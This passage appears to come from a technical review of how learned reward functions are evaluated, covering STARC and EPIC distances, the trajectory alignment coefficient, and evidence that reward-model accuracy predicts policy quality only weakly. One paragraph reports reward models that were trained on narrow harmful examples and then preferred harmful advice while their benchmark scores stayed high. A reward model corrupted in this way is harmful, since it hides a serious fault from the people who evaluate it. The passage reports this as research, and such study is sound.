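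STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) also uses the environment, and it removes one more irrelevant difference, which is how reward is split among an action's possible outcomes when the average stays the same. Suppose an action is equally likely to lead to a firm grip or a loose one. A reward of 10 for the firm grip and 0 for the loose one has the same average as 5 for each, so the engineer's choice between them doesn't change any policy's expected return.

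Skalse and colleagues first convert each reward into a standard form. One option is

$$c(R)(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(S')\big],$$

where $S'$ is the state that the action leads to, and $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under some fixed policy $\pi$, such as acting at random. Subtracting these values removes shaping, and averaging over $S'$ removes differences like the one between the grips. They then divide each converted reward by its size, and measure the distance between the results:

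$$d(R_1, R_2) = \left\lVert \frac{c(R_1)}{\lVert c(R_1)\rVert} - \frac{c(R_2)}{\lVert c(R_2)\rVert} \right\rVert.$$

A reward that becomes zero everywhere stays zero. The distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

For finite environments, Skalse and colleagues prove that a small STARC distance guarantees a small worst-case regret, measured as a share of the gap in return between the best and worst policies. The worst case covers any change of policy that doesn't lower the return under the learned reward, not only a change to the best policy under that reward. They also prove that a large distance means some such change has a large regret. EPIC has neither guarantee for this kind of regret. Its regret bound depends on the size of the expert's reward, which can be large even if the best and worst policies have almost the same return.

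Gleave and colleagues pointed out that no distance can guarantee the converse, that a large distance means high regret, in every environment. If the next state is random regardless of what the agent does, all policies are equally good, and even optimizing the opposite reward causes no regret. STARC avoids this problem by measuring distance for one particular environment, so an engineer who moves a robot to a new environment has to measure the distance again.

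In a test on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the comparable version of STARC. Measuring sizes and distances by absolute values instead of squares raised STARC's correlation to 0.873. Such choices can matter more than the method, since one unsuitable combination reduced the correlation for EPIC's conversion to 0.052.

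STARC is harder to use when states are continuous. For a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues had to estimate the distance from samples. They estimated 0.90 for a shaped version of the true reward, which should have had a distance of 0, and 1.71 for the opposite reward, which should have had a distance of 2. The estimates still put the rewards in the right order, so they could help an engineer choose between models, but they were too inaccurate to show that a given model is close to the true reward.

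Neither method works with a person's ratings alone, because both need the expert's reward for individual steps. Gleave and colleagues suggest training a stand-in for the expert's reward on a large set of human judgements. Errors in the stand-in then add to the measured distance.

### The trajectory alignment coefficient

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, need only a person's ranking. Their *trajectory alignment coefficient* is a version of Kendall's tau that allows for ties:

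$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}.$$

Here $P$ is the number of pairs that the person and the reward function rank in the same order, and $Q$ is the number they rank in opposite orders. $X_0$ is the number of pairs that only the reward function ties, and $Y_0$ is the number that only the person ties.

People can also rank lotteries over runs. In Muslimani and colleagues' example, a reward function gives a successful drive 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A lottery with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash has an expected return of 4, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked, but a person would probably rather stay parked. The person and the reward function agree on the other five of the six pairs these four options form, so the coefficient is $(5-1)/6$, or 0.67.

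Including lotteries makes the coefficient sensitive to the sizes of the gaps between returns. In the five-handover example, the coefficient is 1 for the handovers alone. A lottery with an even chance of handover 1 or 5 has an expected return of 5.5 for the expert, just above handover 3, but 0 for the model, just below handover 3. With this lottery included, the expert and the model rank one of the 15 pairs differently, and the coefficient falls to 0.87.

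Multiplying all returns by a positive constant or adding a constant to them never changes the coefficient. Muslimani and colleagues prove that potential shaping is also guaranteed to leave it unchanged if and only if the two options in every pair have the same distribution of starting states. To get varied runs, they use agents partly trained on different rewards. In their test task, the coefficients from 12 such runs correlated highly with those from 1,200.

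They then asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to choose between pairs of reward functions for a small game in which an agent has to find food and water. Participants picked the reward function that trained the better policy 65% of the time without the coefficient, 93% with it, and 95% with both the coefficient and a chart of the rankings. However, the "expert" ranking came from the game's own performance measure, so it had no human error. The study also didn't count the time an expert would need to produce a ranking.

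*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) tested the coefficient on a racing game and found that it reliably predicted which trained agents would be preferred only with enough comparisons. The full test set had 400 comparisons, but the main experiments collected at most 40, which was probably too few for the coefficient to help.

### Does accuracy predict better policies?

On two of the three flying tasks that Bewley and colleagues tested, reward trees predicted the direction of preferences better than neural networks did, but the agents trained on the trees had higher regret. *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations* (2024) also reports that closer agreement with true returns didn't necessarily lead to better policies.

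For language models, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) finds a weak positive link between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy. Reward models with similar accuracy can produce quite different policies. These findings are hard to check against older work because few alignment studies reported the accuracy of their reward models, as *Elephant in the Room* (2024) points out.

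Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) report the most pessimistic results in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*. They studied reward models for individual users that guide a language model as it writes, because training a separate policy for every user would cost too much. At each step, the program adds a multiple of the reward to the log-probability of each likely next token and picks the token with the highest total.

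They define *policy accuracy* as the share of pairs in which this combined score is higher for the response the user preferred. On summaries of online posts, the rank correlation between reward-model accuracy and policy accuracy was only 0.08 to 0.31, depending on the size of the language model. Raj cites these figures but attributes them to a different dataset. On PRISM, the correlation was 0.17 to 0.29.

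These correlations are imprecise because only eight methods in the first comparison have both accuracies. For eight unrelated pairs of numbers, Kendall's tau has a standard deviation of 0.29. The results therefore rule out a strong link, but there may be a weak one or none.

Policy accuracy is also measured on existing responses, so it doesn't test the text that the guided model writes. To test that text, Rezk and colleagues had models write titles for researchers' abstracts and measured the word overlap with the researchers' own titles. With the largest language model, reward models with accuracies of 85% and 66% gave almost identical overlap, 45.96 and 45.97 out of 100. Across methods, the correlation between reward-model accuracy and overlap was slightly negative. Showing the language model similar examples of the user's preferences, without a reward model, gave an overlap of 48.9. Word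 overlap is a crude measure, since a good title can use different words, but it doesn't depend on any reward model.

Evaluating the text with the same reward model that guided it would have hidden the problem. The 85% model scored the titles it had guided higher than unguided ones 99.9% of the time, although the overlap had risen by only half a point.

Part of the failure may come from the guidance method, which has to score unfinished responses, and standard reward models are unreliable on those. But Rezk and colleagues included one method because it trains a reward for every token, and it had the same problem. The reward's unit also affects the guidance but not the accuracy. Raj found a related effect when training a policy. Without calibration, the policy collapsed once it had moved a certain distance from the original model. Calibration prevented this without changing pair accuracy.

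An average can also hide a serious fault in one area. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) trained reward models on a narrow set of harmful examples. Two of the models then preferred harmful advice in 86% to 97% of new pairs from other areas. Their overall benchmark scores fell by less than 5.5 points, and they still scored higher than an unmodified reward model built on a different language model.

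Some newer evidence is more positive. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that a reward model's accuracy on its benchmark tracks the quality of the resulting policies much better than accuracy on other benchmarks does. It tested two ways of using the reward model: picking the best of several complete responses, and training a policy on the model's scores with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. In both, the reward model normally scores complete responses, as it does in the accuracy test, whereas in Rezk and colleagues' guidance method it scores unfinished ones. This difference may explain much of the disagreement, although the two studies also used different data and measures of quality.
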